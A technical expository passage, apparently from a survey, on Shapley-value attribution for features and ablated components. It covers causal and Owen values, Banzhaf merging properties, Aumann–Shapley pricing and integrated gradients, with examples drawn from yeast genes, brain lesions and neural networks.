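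Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, change v but keep the ordinary average over all orders, so all four axioms still hold. They define v(S) as the expected output if someone set the features in S to their observed values and let the consequences follow. Unlike conditional expectations, this definition takes into account why features are correlated. Setting a cause changes its effects, but setting an effect does not change its causes. If two features are correlated because of a hidden common cause, neither gets credit for the other's effect on the output.

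One of their examples is a model that predicts bicycle rentals from temperature and does not use the season, although the season influences the temperature. Suppose the temperature on a mild winter day lowers the prediction by 120 rentals, whereas a typical winter temperature would lower it by 200. The rules divide the −120 as follows.

| Rule | Season | Temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Features treated as unrelated | 0 | −120 |
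| Causal Shapley value | −100 | −20 |
| Causal Shapley value, season always first | −200 | +80 |

The last row is easy to interpret as winter lowering rentals by 200 and the unusually mild weather restoring 80. The middle row averages these values with those from the opposite order, in which temperature accounts for the whole change. Heskes and colleagues consider both rows defensible. They also split each feature's value into a direct and an indirect part, and here the season's value is entirely indirect.

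Their main objection to fixed orders is that a causal link with no effect can change the result. Suppose a model outputs 1 if exactly one of two independent binary features is 1. When the output is 1, each feature gets ¼. If the user specifies that the first feature precedes the second but has no causal effect on it, the asymmetric values give the first feature 0 and the second ½. In a deep network this problem could arise constantly, because the architecture places every attention head before all heads in later layers, including those it hardly affects.

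The user also has to supply the causal structure. In the software package *shapr* (2025), the user specifies a partial order of the features and, for causal Shapley values, which groups of features have hidden common causes. To test how much such choices matter, Lee and colleagues replaced Frye and colleagues' coarse order of the census features with a more detailed graph, which noticeably changed the values. Most changes to a single link of that graph produced a relative shift in the values below 0.05, but a few links had much larger effects. By the same measure, adding the single constraint that *RAD18* precede *REV3* shifts the yeast values by 0.74.

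### Why the effect of order reverses

In Frye and colleagues' method, a cause that enters first gets credit for its downstream effects, but in an ablation experiment, a necessary first stage that is restored first gets none. If feature A determines feature B and the model uses only B, knowing A is enough to predict the model's output, so A gets the credit. When component A feeds component B and the system needs both, restoring A has no effect on the outcome until B is restored too, so the credit goes to B.

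| System | Neither | Only A | Only B | Both | Value of A if first | Value of A if last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Components switched off by ablation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Features set to their observed values | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

When A and B are features, setting A also gives B the right value, so setting either one is enough. When they are components, A's signal cannot reach the output while B is ablated, so both are necessary. The two tables are duals, and entering first in one is equivalent to entering last in the other. To give the first stage full credit, an experimenter must therefore restore it last, or equivalently start with the intact system and ablate the stages in causal order. Applying the feature method directly would mean restoring the components in causal order, which gives all the credit to the last stage.

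The reversal does not occur with every type of intervention. Researchers can also run a network on a corrupted input, restore chosen components to their activity on the original input, and let the rest compute normally. If they restore only A, B receives the correct signal and the output recovers. The output also recovers if they restore only B. This produces the second row of the table, in which A gets full credit if it enters first.

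Both orders give all the credit to one of the two components, even though losing either one does the same damage. That may suit someone who wants to trace a result to its root cause, but the equal shares that the symmetry axiom requires are better for predicting the effect of damage.

### Credit for connections

*Shapley Flow* (Wang, Wiens and Lundberg, 2020) assigns credit to connections, which avoids choosing between early and late stages. Wang and colleagues criticize asymmetric values for giving all the credit to the root cause, and causal Shapley values for making a feature less important just because the analysis also includes its effects. Their method assumes a known causal graph without cycles. When a connection is removed, its target keeps using the source's baseline value, as though a message had not arrived. A connection's value is the change in output when its message arrives,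 averaged over permitted sequences of messages.

The method applies linearity and the dummy axiom to connections, but it does not keep symmetry. Efficiency applies to every cut that separates the graph's sources from its output, so the values of the connections crossing any such cut must add up to the whole change in output. The method also adds an axiom called boundary consistency, which requires a connection to have the same value for every cut it crosses.

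In the chain from A to B to the output, each connection is the only one crossing its cut, so each gets 1. If A instead feeds two components that each add half of the output, all four connections get ½. Wang and colleagues define a node's importance as the sum over its outgoing connections, which gives A a value of 1 and the other two components ½ each. These node values sum to 2, so they are not shares of a single total.

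Wang and colleagues designed the method for causal graphs of input features, and users often have to guess those graphs. In a feedforward network, the graph of components is known exactly, so the method might be easier to justify there. The method does not apply directly to recurrent systems because their graphs contain cycles, such as the self-connection of neuron 0 in the Space Invaders network. One would have to treat that neuron at each time step as a separate node.

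### The influence of each brain region on every other

An experimenter can also keep the Shapley value but measure the effect on each component separately, instead of on a single final output. *A general framework for characterizing optimal communication in brain networks* (Fakhar, Hadaeghi et al., 2025) does this for a simulated human brain. The simulation divides the cortex into 219 regions, with connections taken from brain scans of 70 healthy people. In the main model, each region's activity depends on a weighted sum of its inputs plus noise.

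Fakhar and colleagues then took each region in turn as the target and used its activity over time as the performance measure. They lesioned the other regions by setting all of those regions' incoming and outgoing connections to zero. With 1,000 lesion combinations for each pair of regions and ten repetitions, one such analysis took about 480 million simulated lesions. The contribution of one region to another is a time series, which they reduced to a single number by taking its variance. The result is a matrix of influences instead of one value per region.

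Regions influenced others to which they had no direct connection. Fakhar and colleagues compared the matrix with several theories of how signals travel through the brain. Communicability, which assumes that signals spread along many parallel routes and fade at each step, correlated with the matrix at 0.94. Measures based only on the shortest route fitted less well. But communicability underestimated the longer routes, and a related model with slower fading explained 99.7% of the variance. Influence declined notably after about eight steps.

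The most influential regions were highly connected hubs, such as the precuneus and the anterior cingulate cortex. Connection strength predicted the influence between directly connected regions with a correlation of 0.95, but some hubs with weak direct links influenced each other much more than those links would suggest. Fakhar and colleagues attribute the extra influence to signals that arrive by parallel routes.

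The matrix separates A's influence on B from B's influence on the output, which a single list of Shapley values cannot do. But chains still cause a problem within each target. If A's signal reaches C only through B, lesioning either A or B removes it. In a linear model, the Shapley value therefore credits half of A's signal to B. Because variance scales with the square of the signal, A is credited with only a quarter of the variance that its signal causes in C. So part of the measured decline with distance could come from the attribution rule, which divides a signal among more regions when its route is longer.

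Fakhar and colleagues call the matrix the "optimal influence" and interpret it as the equilibrium that regions would reach if each maximized its influence. This interpretation goes beyond the calculation, which averages lesion effects in a fixed model without maximizing anything. They acknowledge that the assumption may not fully hold and that testing it would require lesions at many sites in living brains, which is not currently feasible.

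The main model reproduced the measured correlations between regions only loosely (r = 0.23). This may not matter much for the influence matrix, which hardly changed when Fakhar and colleagues used nonlinear dynamics or left the model unfitted. The match with the theories of signal spread depended more on the wiring. The predictions of the theory that fit the human network almost perfectly had a correlation of 0.92 with the influences in a macaque network of 29 regions, but only 0.21 in a mouse network of 112.

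## How the division into components changes the result

The simulated brain had 219 components because Fakhar and colleagues divided the cortex into 219 regions, and they could have used larger or smaller ones. Dividing the same brain differently usually changes the Shapley values, including the combined value of parts that the experimenter has only relabelled.

### Splitting and merging

Suppose a system's performance is 1 when it has both A and B, and 0 when either is missing, so each has a Shapley value of ½. If A is instead counted as two halves, each also necessary, the three components get ⅓ each, and A's halves get ⅔ in total. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution*, use this example to show how owners of training data could earn more by registering under several names. If A is divided into k necessary parts, its total is k/(k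 + 1), which approaches 1 as k grows. With ten parts, A gets 0.91 and B gets 0.09, although losing either one does the same damage.

The size and direction of the change depend on how the two halves of A work together, which an experimenter who has only ablated A as a whole cannot know. The table shows three possibilities, and in each one ablating all of A eliminates performance.

| How the halves of A work | Shapley value of A (both halves) | Shapley value of B | Banzhaf value of A (both halves) | Banzhaf value of B |
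|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both halves needed | ⅔ | ⅓ | ½ | ¼ |
| Each does half the work | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| Either half is enough | ⅓ | ⅔ | ½ | ¾ |

The last row has the same values as a system in which A has a true copy as a backup.

Merging components has the opposite effect. If we treat *RAD18* and *REV3* in the compact yeast function as one component, we ignore every strain that lacks just one of them. Although no measurement has changed, their joint Shapley value falls from 0.672 to 0.613, while the value for *RAD24* rises from 0.185 to 0.218 and the value for *ELG1* rises from 0.143 to 0.168.

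The difference comes from the 0.20 dividend, which belongs to the set of *RAD18*, *REV3* and *RAD24*. As separate genes, *RAD18* and *REV3* get two thirds of it, but as one component they get only half. The 0.17 dividend is split in half either way, because its set, *RAD18* and *RAD24*, has two members before and after the merger. In general, two components in a set of t members receive 2/t of its dividend separately and 1/(t − 1) after merging. These fractions are equal when t is 2, and the second is smaller for every larger set.

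If the dividends of larger sets are negative, merging players can raise their joint value. Casajus considers three players, any two of whom can produce a worth of 1, and asks whether the equal split should change if two of them form a bloc. The bloc can produce everything alone, so its Shapley value is 1, up from the ⅔ its members had between them. The third player's value drops from ⅓ to zero.

Under an efficient rule, if merging two components changes their combined share, the shares of the other components must change by the opposite amount. Game theorists don't necessarily regard this as a defect. *Balanced externalities and the Shapley value* (McQuillin and Sugden, 2018) characterizes the Shapley value using efficiency, equal gains in two-player games, and a condition on these side effects of mergers.

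### The merging property of the Banzhaf value

In the table above, the Banzhaf values of the two halves of A sum to ½ in every row. Lehrer (1988), in *An axiomatization of the Banzhaf value*, showed that a merged pair always gets the sum of its members' separate values. No other rule has this property and also agrees with the Banzhaf value in systems of two components. In the yeast function, *RAD18* has 0.3875 and *REV3* has 0.2175, which sum to 0.605. The merged component gets the same value, 0.26 + 0.37/2 + 0.27/2 + 0.10/4 = 0.605.

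The property holds because each additional member of a set halves every member's share of the set's dividend. In a set of t members, two members each get 1/2^(t−1) of the dividend, or 1/2^(t−2) together. Merging them leaves a set of t − 1 members, in which the merged member also gets 1/2^(t−2).

Lehrer's main set of axioms uses a weaker condition, that merging two components never lowers their joint value. He combined it with versions of symmetry, additivity and the dummy axiom, which all semivalues satisfy. Many rules satisfy those three, so he needed a further condition to select one. Adding efficiency instead selects the Shapley value, and efficiency is also a condition about merging. Casajus (2010), in *Amalgamating players, symmetry, and the Banzhaf value*, points out that an efficient rule keeps the sum of the values the same when all components merge into one. The merging property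 requires the same when any two merge. In a system of two components, these conditions are identical, and the Shapley and Banzhaf values are equal. The conditions conflict once there are three components. If all three are necessary, symmetry and efficiency give each ⅓, so two of them have ⅔ together. After those two merge, only two components remain, and the same axioms give the merged one ½.

Casajus also proves that the merging property and the dummy axiom together imply the Banzhaf value, without assuming symmetry or additivity. For an additive rule, the merging property follows from Lehrer's weaker condition, because that condition must hold for −v as well as for v, and a merger that raised the joint value under v would lower it under −v. An experimenter who switches from accuracy to error rates reverses the sign of v.

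However, the property covers only two components at a time. Describing two components as one preserves their total Banzhaf value but can change the values of the others. For example, the Banzhaf values of *RAD18*, *REV3* and *RAD24* sum to 0.765, but merging all three genes gives a component with a value of 0.815. Merging *RAD18* with *REV3* first keeps their total at 0.605 and raises the value of *RAD24* from 0.16 to 0.21. Merging *RAD24* into the pair then adds 0.21.

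Splitting a component into more than two parts instead lowers its total Banzhaf value. If A consists of three necessary parts, their values sum to ⅜ instead of ½, and with ten parts they sum to only 0.01. Burnat and Davidson observe that this discourages owners of data from splitting. That is useful in a market, but when the values are used as a measurement, a total that shrinks towards zero is as misleading as one that grows.

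When Banzhaf values are rescaled to percentages, merging even two components can change their combined share. *RAD18* and *REV3* together have 68% of the total as separate genes but 62% as one component.

### The Owen value

An experimenter may want to treat *RAD18* and *REV3* as a unit relative to the other genes but still give each its own score. Guillermo Owen proposed a rule for this in 1977. The groups first play a game among themselves, then each group divides its payoff among its members in an internal game, and the Shapley value determines the payoffs in both games (Calvo and Gutiérrez, 2013).

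Suppose the experimenter has sorted the components into m groups, and component i belongs to a group G with g members. The Owen value of i is

ωᵢ(v) = Σ Σ [ |T|!(m − |T| − 1)!/m! ] · [ |K|!(g − |K| − 1)!/g! ] · [ v(Q ∪ K ∪ {i}) − v(Q ∪ K) ].

The outer sum runs over all collections T of other groups, and Q contains all the components in those groups. The inner sum runs over all sets K of other members of G. This is equivalent to restoring the groups in random order, and restoring all the components of each group, also in random order, before starting on the next group.

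The rule divides each dividend equally among the groups that have members in its set, then divides each group's share equally among those members. If *RAD18* and *REV3* form a group, *RAD24* gets half of the 0.20 term and the two grouped genes get a quarter each. The table shows the values for the compact yeast function under several groupings.

| Genes grouped together | *RAD18* | *REV3* | *RAD24* | *ELG1* |
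|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Shapley value) | 0.425 | 0.247 | 0.185 | 0.143 |
| *RAD18* with *REV3* | 0.396 | 0.218 | 0.218 | 0.168 |
| *RAD24* with *ELG1* | 0.442 | 0.247 | 0.177 | 0.135 |
| Both pairs | 0.413 | 0.218 | 0.210 | 0.160 |

In the second row, *RAD18* and *REV3* sum to 0.613, the value they had as a single component. The Owen value guarantees this for every group. Forming the group also lowers each gene's value by 0.029. The reductions are equal because, under the Owen value, if either of two members left a group, the other's value would change by the same amount. The reduction is proportionally larger for *REV3*, which has the smaller value. *REV3* is clearly second in the Shapley ranking, but in the second row it falls marginally behind *RAD24* (0.2175 against 0.2183).

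*Highly mutually dependent unions and new axiomatizations of the Owen value* (2025) lists the five axioms from which Owen derived his rule. Efficiency, additivity and the zero case of the dummy axiom carry over from the Shapley value. Two narrower axioms replace symmetry:

- Symmetry within groups. Two members of the same group with the same marginal contributions get the same number.
- Symmetry between groups. If two groups add the same amount to every collection of the other groups, their totals are equal.

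Wiese (2010), in *Applied cooperative game theory*, notes that without symmetry between groups, the other axioms do not determine the Owen value. If every component is its own group, symmetry within groups has no effect because no group contains two components, so a rule could divide the dividends in any fixed proportions.

The Owen value violates ordinary symmetry, which requires equal values for players that v treats alike. In Casajus's example, any two of the three productive players are enough. If the first two form a group, the Owen values are ½, ½ and 0, although v treats all three alike. Naudot and colleagues explain that the grouping restricts which coalitions can form, so the rule evaluates equivalent players in different contexts. The third player is not a dummy, because it would be necessary if one of the others were missing. But the Owen value uses only orders in which the third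 player is restored before or after the whole group, when it makes no difference. So even if restoring a component never harms performance, a component that isn't a dummy can have an Owen value of zero, whereas its Shapley value would have to be positive.

### What justifies a grouping

The Owen value leaves out every state in which two or more groups are partly intact. This is reasonable if such states rarely occur, as with brain regions that depend on the same artery. Naudot and colleagues suggest grouping a model's input features by source or by similarity of meaning. Similarity seems a weaker reason to group components, since two attention heads with the same role can still fail separately.

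The purpose of the analysis can also justify a grouping. A biologist who wants to compare the proteins that load the clamp with the rest of the repair system has reason to group *RAD24* with *ELG1*. A biologist interested in the route through the *REV3* polymerase might group *RAD18* with *REV3* instead. The value of *RAD18* is 0.442 under the first grouping and 0.396 under the second, so the grouping needs a reason independent of the results. Analysts may also be tempted to group components to save computation, because with 16 components in four groups of four, the Owen value requires only 464 of the 65,536 combinations.

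Groups also count equally whatever their size, which is why *RAD18* and *REV3* lose credit when they are grouped. In 1989, Levy and McLean proposed weighted groups, and the weights can be set by size. The pair then gets two thirds of the 0.20 term, as it did when the genes were separate, but it also gets two thirds of the 0.17 term, which involves only *RAD18*. Weighting by size therefore overcorrects in this case, raising the pair's total to 0.737, compared with 0.672 when the genes were separate.

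### Rules that resist splitting

In markets for training data, contributors could profit from choosing the division. Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Faithful Group Shapley Value*, call it a "shell company attack" when the owner of a dataset divides it among several nominal owners to increase the total payment. They prove that this pays on average if

U(s + 3) − 3U(s + 2) + 3U(s + 1) − U(s) > 0,

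where U(s) is the expected performance of a model trained on s examples. For s = 0, the left side is the dividend of a set of three examples. The condition fits learning that levels off. If performance is 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875 with zero to three examples, the expression equals 0.125. So splitting can pay when the parts are partly redundant as well as when all of them are necessary.

Lee and colleagues therefore add an axiom, faithfulness, which requires a group's value to stay the same however the other data are grouped. The only rule that satisfies both faithfulness and group versions of the four Shapley axioms adds up the individual Shapley values of the group's members. Under this rule, *RAD18* and *REV3* have a combined value of 0.672 however the other genes are grouped. The Owen value violates faithfulness, since grouping *RAD24* with *ELG1* raises *RAD18*'s value from 0.425 to 0.442.

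But the faithful rule requires a smallest unit that everyone accepts. A training example is a fairly natural one, but components seldom have an equivalent. A geneticist can delete part of a gene, and an experimenter can ablate a neuron's connections separately, as Fakhar and Hilgetag did in their game-playing network. Different choices of smallest unit give different sums for the larger units.

Burnat and Davidson prove that no rule can pay every registered name its Shapley value and also prevent owners from gaining by using several names. Their alternative sorts similar examples into clusters, then applies a semivalue to the clusters. In tests on synthetic classification tasks, attackers who submitted copies or near-copies under extra names received 1.74 times the honest payment under the Shapley value and 0.96 times under the cluster method. If an owner divides a dataset into parts that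 have nothing in common, detecting the split requires evidence other than similarity, such as links between accounts.

Splitting a neuron into several components can bias results, even though nobody earns money by doing so. Researchers probably make the finest divisions in the structures they know best, which raises a structure's total attribution if its parts depend on one another. To treat several parts as one component, they would need anatomical or functional evidence, such as the parts always failing together.

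### Choices of grain in practice

The available intervention often determines how finely a system can be divided. In the nematode experiments that Kaufman and colleagues reanalysed, the laser destroyed either both neurons of a pair or neither. The results therefore cannot show whether the left and right neurons differ, or how they would share the pair's value. The analysis also covered only eight of the 16 pairs in the worm's chemical sense. The other eight were not players, so any contribution they make is part of the fixed background.

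Researchers who study stroke patients have more freedom in choosing components, because they can apply any atlas to a brain scan. Zavaglia and colleagues used eight regions per hemisphere, some of which were whole lobes. *Analysis of clinical anatomical correlates of motor deficits in stroke* used 150 regions and fibre tracts, plus a component for the rest of the brain. The 2¹⁵¹ combinations made an exact calculation impossible, so the researchers sampled 1,000 orders of the components. They repeated the estimate on 1,000 resampled versions of the data from 272 patients.

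The strongest contributions to movement of the left limbs came from the internal capsule, the corticospinal tract and the fibres that link the cortex to the cerebellum, all in the right hemisphere. The earlier, coarser study did not treat any of these bundles of nerve fibres as a separate component, so it could not have given them their own values, however important they were. That study also measured a different outcome, a general score of stroke severity, so the division into regions is not the only reason the results differ.

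The division in the later study also changed during the analysis. After each round, the researchers moved the weakest regions into the rest of the brain and recalculated the values. They stopped when they had the smallest set of regions for which the rest made no significant contribution. The same procedure applied to the compact yeast function would first merge *CTF18* and *ELG1*, then add *RAD24*, then *REV3*. The value of *RAD18* would rise from 0.425 to 0.442 and finally to 0.5, while that of the rest would rise from 0.143 to 0.312 and then to 0.5. Naudot and colleagues warn against comparing such numbers, because each partition defines a different game. The rise in *RAD18*'s value is therefore not evidence that the gene became more important as the weaker genes were merged.

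Monitoring the value of the rest is a sensible but possibly weak safeguard. It should reveal regions that matter jointly but not individually. However, the study recorded damage as a percentage of each region's volume, and a lesion covers only a small part of a component that includes most of the brain. The calculation presumably requires predictions for patients in whom that entire component is damaged. No such patients exist, so a small predicted effect is little evidence of what losing those regions would do.

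At the other extreme, a single attention head can be the whole system. *Circuit Fingerprints* treats a head's three channels (queries, keys and values) as the players. The researchers ran each head with all eight combinations of original and corrupted channels, and measured how well its output matched the direction that separates the right answer from the wrong one. On the name-completion task, queries dominated in the name movers and keys in the S-inhibition heads.

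An attention head can be treated as three players (queries, keys and values), but treating it as two is equally defensible, because queries and keys together determine where the head attends and values determine what it copies from there. Suppose the head produces its normal output only if all three channels carry the original information. The value channel then gets a third of the credit in the three-player game, but half if queries and keys count as one player.

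## Graded lesions and the Aumann–Shapley value

Ablation either removes a component or leaves it intact, but real damage is often partial. *Game theoretical mapping of white matter contributions to visuospatial attention* studied strokes that had destroyed between 0% and 88% of each nerve-fibre bundle. In an artificial network, an experimenter can multiply a neuron's output by 0.4 as easily as by 0.

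To describe such states, let xᵢ be the intactness of component i, from 0 (fully ablated) to 1 (fully intact), and let f(x₁, …, xₙ) be the performance at those levels. The table v contains only the values of f where every level is 0 or 1. Owen's multilinear extension is also a function of x₁, …, xₙ, but its xᵢ is the probability that component i works fully.

### The Aumann–Shapley value

Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley extended the Shapley value to games with a continuum of players in 1974. For components with graded intactness, their rule becomes

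ASᵢ(f) = ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(t, t, …, t) dt.

To measure the Aumann–Shapley value of component i, an experimenter starts from the fully ablated system and raises the intactness of all components together. At each level t, the experimenter measures how sensitive performance is to a small further improvement in i alone, then averages these sensitivities over t. At each level the components' sensitivities add up to the rate at which performance rises, so the values sum to the difference in performance between the intact and the fully ablated system.

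When f = x₁x₂², for example, performance is 1 with both components intact and 0 if either is gone, so each has a Shapley value of ½. The sensitivity to component 1 is x₂², which averages ⅓ along the line, and the sensitivity to component 2 is 2x₁x₂, which averages ⅔. Component 2 gets the larger Aumann–Shapley value because partial damage to it is worse: halving x₂ alone reduces performance to ¼, whereas halving x₁ alone reduces it to ½.

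In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) show that the Aumann–Shapley rule always divides a product of powers in proportion to the exponents. If two components have exponents of 100 and 1, the first gets 100/101 of the credit. They consider an equal split naive in this case, but it is reasonable if components only ever fail completely.

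If f is multilinear, meaning that performance changes linearly with each component's level while the others stay fixed, the two rules agree because every exponent is 1 and both rules split each dividend equally. The compact yeast function is multilinear as written, but the experimenters tested only complete knockouts, so they could not know how survival responds when a gene is partly active. The table shows the Aumann–Shapley values for three possible responses to *RAD18*.

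| Survival varies with | *RAD18* | *REV3* | *RAD24* | *ELG1* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the activity of *RAD18* | 0.425 | 0.247 | 0.185 | 0.143 |
| its square | 0.592 | 0.174 | 0.132 | 0.103 |
| its square root | 0.273 | 0.313 | 0.233 | 0.180 |

All three functions predict the same survival for every combination of knockouts. The second row matches the weighted Shapley value in which *RAD18* has double weight, so a measurable response curve would justify the weight in this case. In the third row, half the normal activity of *RAD18* preserves 71% of survival, and *REV3* receives more credit than *RAD18*.

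The result also depends on the scale of intactness. If an experimenter recorded the intactness of component 2 as y = x₂², the first example would become f = x₁y, and each component would get ½. The Shapley value does not have this problem, because it uses only the values 0 and 1, which stay the same when squared. An experimenter who uses the Aumann–Shapley value therefore needs a reason to choose a particular scale, such as the fraction of neurons that survive.

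### The cost-sharing axioms

The axioms for this rule come from economics, where xᵢ is the quantity of a good, f is the cost of producing all the goods, and the rule sets a price per unit. Samet and Tauman (1982), in *The Determination of Marginal Cost Prices under a Set of Axioms*, report that Billera, Heath and Raanan first proposed such prices for telephone calls, and that Cornell University adopted them for its internal bills. Billera and Heath's *Allocation of Shared Costs* and Mirman and Tauman's *Demand Compatible Equitable Cost Sharing Prices*, both from 1982, then independently derived the prices from axioms stated only in terms of costs and quantities, without game theory.

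Samet and Tauman state five axioms. Two are additivity and efficiency, which they call cost sharing. The others are:

- Rescaling. If the unit changes from kilograms to tons, the price per unit changes to match, so the total charge stays the same.
- Consistency. If cost depends only on the total amount of several goods, each has the price per unit that the total would have as a single good. Red and blue cars that cost the same to make should therefore have the same price.
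- Positivity. If producing more never lowers the cost, no price is negative.

For differentiable functions that start at zero, only the Aumann–Shapley prices satisfy all five axioms. Without efficiency, the other four allow any weighted average of the sensitivities over the levels t along the same line. This is the graded version of the theorem on semivalues by Dubey, Neyman and Weber. Putting all the weight on t = 1 gives the sensitivities of the intact system, which are like single-knockout effects but for very small lesions. In the example, these sensitivities are 1 and 2, which sum to 3.

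Symmetry and the dummy axiom are not on the list, but Haimanko (2001), in *Cost sharing*, shows that they follow from the other axioms. Consistency implies symmetry. To derive the dummy axiom, we can split a component that never affects performance into two pieces, 30% and 70% of the whole. By rescaling and consistency, their values must be in the ratio 30 to 70. But exchanging the pieces changes nothing, since neither affects performance, so by symmetry their values must also be equal. Both values must therefore be zero.

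Consistency also matters when choosing how finely to divide a component. Suppose component 2 in the example is a brain region with k interchangeable parts, and x₂ is the fraction of parts that are intact. If the experimenter ablates the parts separately, the Shapley value of component 1 is (2k + 1)/(6k). This is 0.50 for one part, 0.42 for two and 0.35 for ten, and it approaches ⅓, the Aumann–Shapley value, as k grows. Sprumont's *On the discrete version of the Aumann-Shapley cost-sharing method* (2005) defines the prices the same way, as the Shapley value of a game in which every unit of every good is a player.

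This gives experimenters a reason to use the rule for a region with many similar neurons, since partial damage to the region is complete damage to some of its neurons. *Aumann-Shapley Pricing* proves that, for goods that come in whole units, the method is the only one that satisfies additivity, the dummy axiom and a condition that nobody gains by splitting or merging demands. But consistency applies only when the parts can replace one another unit for unit. If a region works only with both of its halves, performance does not depend on their total, so the axiom does not guarantee that the region's value stays the same when an experimenter splits it.

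### Two other rules for graded levels

In 1999, Eric Friedman and Hervé Moulin compared the Aumann–Shapley method with two alternatives. The Shapley–Shubik method raises each component from zero to its final level in one step and averages over all orders, so it is the ordinary Shapley value of the end points. The serial method raises all components at the same speed and stops each at its final level. The Aumann–Shapley method raises them in proportion to their final levels, so they all finish together.

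The table shows the three rules' results for f = x₁x₂², first with the system intact and then with component 2 half intact. The first number in each pair is for component 1.

| Rule | Levels 1 and 1 | Levels 1 and ½ |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley–Shubik | ½ and ½ | ⅛ and ⅛ |
| Aumann–Shapley | ⅓ and ⅔ | 1/12 and 1/6 |
| Serial | ⅓ and ⅔ | 1/6 and 1/12 |

When all components end at 1, the serial and Aumann–Shapley methods follow the same line. In the half-damaged system, the serial method credits component 1 with everything it adds after component 2 has stopped, so component 2's credit does not depend on how far component 1 goes beyond it. In cost sharing, this protects people with small demands from the costs of large ones, but damaged components do not need this protection. The method also compares the components' levels directly, so it makes sense only if "half intact" means the same thing for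 both.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn cite Friedman and Moulin's work for the result that no cost-sharing method can have every desirable property.

### Path methods in neural networks

The Aumann–Shapley value entered machine learning in 2017 as integrated gradients, a method by Mukund Sundararajan, Ankur Taly and Qiqi Yan for attributing a prediction to input features. The method averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline input, such as a black image, to the actual input. This typically takes 20 to 300 gradient calculations, according to *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022).

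Any other route from baseline to input also defines an attribution method, called a path method. Restoring features one at a time follows a route along the edges of the cube of possible levels. The Shapley value averages the attributions from all n! routes of this kind, while integrated gradients uses only the diagonal.

Conductance, which Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan introduced in 2018, extends the method to neurons inside a network. It still fades the input in along a straight line. If Hⱼ is the activity of neuron j at stage t, and G is the output as a function of the activities in that neuron's layer, then

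conductance of j = ∫₀¹ (∂G/∂Hⱼ) · (dHⱼ/dt) dt.

The first factor is the output's sensitivity to the neuron, and the second is the rate at which the neuron's activity changes. Since every change in the output passes through each layer, the conductances within a layer sum to the total change. Two neurons in a chain belong to different layers, so each gets full credit.

To compute conductance, the experimenter fades the input and leaves the network intact, so conductance does not measure the effect of damaging neurons. The neurons take whatever activities the faded input produces, and these can rise and fall again as the input fades. This avoids artificial combinations of half-ablated neurons, but a backup neuron that stays idle for every faded input gets no credit.

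Lundstrom and colleagues tested whether conductance identifies important neurons in ResNet-152, an image classifier. In an early convolutional layer, zeroing neurons in descending order of conductance quickly destroyed accuracy, while zeroing them in ascending order generally preserved it better than random pruning. In the second-to-last layer, the order made little difference, which they attribute to importance being spread evenly among its neurons.

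They also traced the attribution given to part of an image back to neurons. In a picture of two traffic lights, they removed the 1% of neurons most responsible for the attribution to the right-hand light. The network's confidence rose from 0.981 to 0.996, and the attribution moved to the left-hand light. The network could apparently use either light, so the neurons' high scores did not mean that the classification needed them.

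In 2024, Michael Hanna, Sandro Pezzelle and Yonatan Belinkov applied integrated gradients to the connections of circuits in language models, along a path between a corrupted input and the original.

### Which axioms make the path straight

The 2017 paper claimed that only path methods satisfy the dummy axiom, linearity, efficiency and implementation invariance, which requires equal attributions for networks that compute the same function. It based this claim on Friedman's theorem on cost sharing. Lundstrom and colleagues point out that the theorem assumes that costs never fall as quantities rise and that no share is negative. Neither assumption holds for networks, and the claim is false if "path methods" means averages over monotone paths, as in Friedman's theorem.

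Suppose a system has two components and its performance is x₁x₂. Along the path, we restore component 1, restore component 2, ablate 1, ablate 2, restore 1 and restore 2. Restoring component 2 raises performance from 0 to 1 twice, and ablating component 1 lowers it from 1 to 0 once, so component 2 gets a value of 2 and component 1 gets −1. This rule satisfies all four axioms but gives a negative value to a component whose restoration never lowers performance.

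Lundstrom and colleagues repair the claim by adding an axiom, non-decreasing positivity, which forbids negative values if performance never falls on the way from the baseline to the input. Only averages over paths on which no level moves backwards then satisfy all the axioms. Weber's monotonicity condition plays the same role for averages over orders.

But the Shapley value is such an average too, so the repaired theorem does not single out the straight line. The 2017 paper did so by requiring symmetry and a single path. Lerma and Lucas objected in 2021 that symmetry still allows a path that is straight whenever two features share the same baseline and final values, and bends otherwise. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn rule this out by requiring that attributions not depend on units, such as Celsius or Fahrenheit. The problem does not arise for an intact system whose components all go from 0 to 1.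 For components, the more doubtful requirement is the single path, which saves computation but has no bearing on what a component contributes.

Another of their characterizations does not assume a path. It uses symmetric monotonicity, which extends the idea behind Young's condition to comparisons between different components. If performance is at least as sensitive to component j under g as to component i under f, at every combination of levels, then j's value under g must be at least as large as i's under f. For example, if f = x₁³/3 and g = x₁²x₂, then the sensitivity of f to component 1 and the sensitivity of g to component 2 are both x₁². The Aumann–Shapley value is ⅓ in both cases, but the Shapley value is ⅓ for component 1 under f and ½ for component 2 under g. An experimenter who thinks that equal sensitivities should mean equal values therefore has a reason to prefer the straight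 path.

*Monte Carlo Multi-Feature Baseline Shapley (MMBS)* (Schut, van Liere and van Leeuwen, 2026) shows that the more familiar axioms allow many methods. Its method puts the features in a random order, restores them in batches of m along a straight path within each batch, and averages over the orders. A batch size of 1 gives the Shapley value of the end points (baseline Shapley), and a single batch of all n features gives integrated gradients. At every batch size, the method satisfies the same eight axioms, including efficiency, linearity, symmetry and the dummy axiom.

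Schut and colleagues therefore had to choose the batch size on practical grounds. In image classifiers, even large batches gave maps very similar to estimates of baseline Shapley, using a small fraction of the computation. They compared their method with nine configurations of existing methods by deleting the highest-ranked features first and measuring how quickly the network's score fell. Their method did best on all three networks. However, deletion replaces features completely, so this test may favour rules close to the Shapley value over integrated gradients.

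### Where the straight path fails

On the straight path, all components are equally damaged at every point. This could suit a toxin that weakens every neuron to the same degree, but a stroke may destroy most of one region and spare the next. A network with all its neurons at half strength may also behave in ways that no intact or realistically damaged network does. The Shapley value also includes unrealistic states, but an experimenter can at least create them by ordinary ablation.

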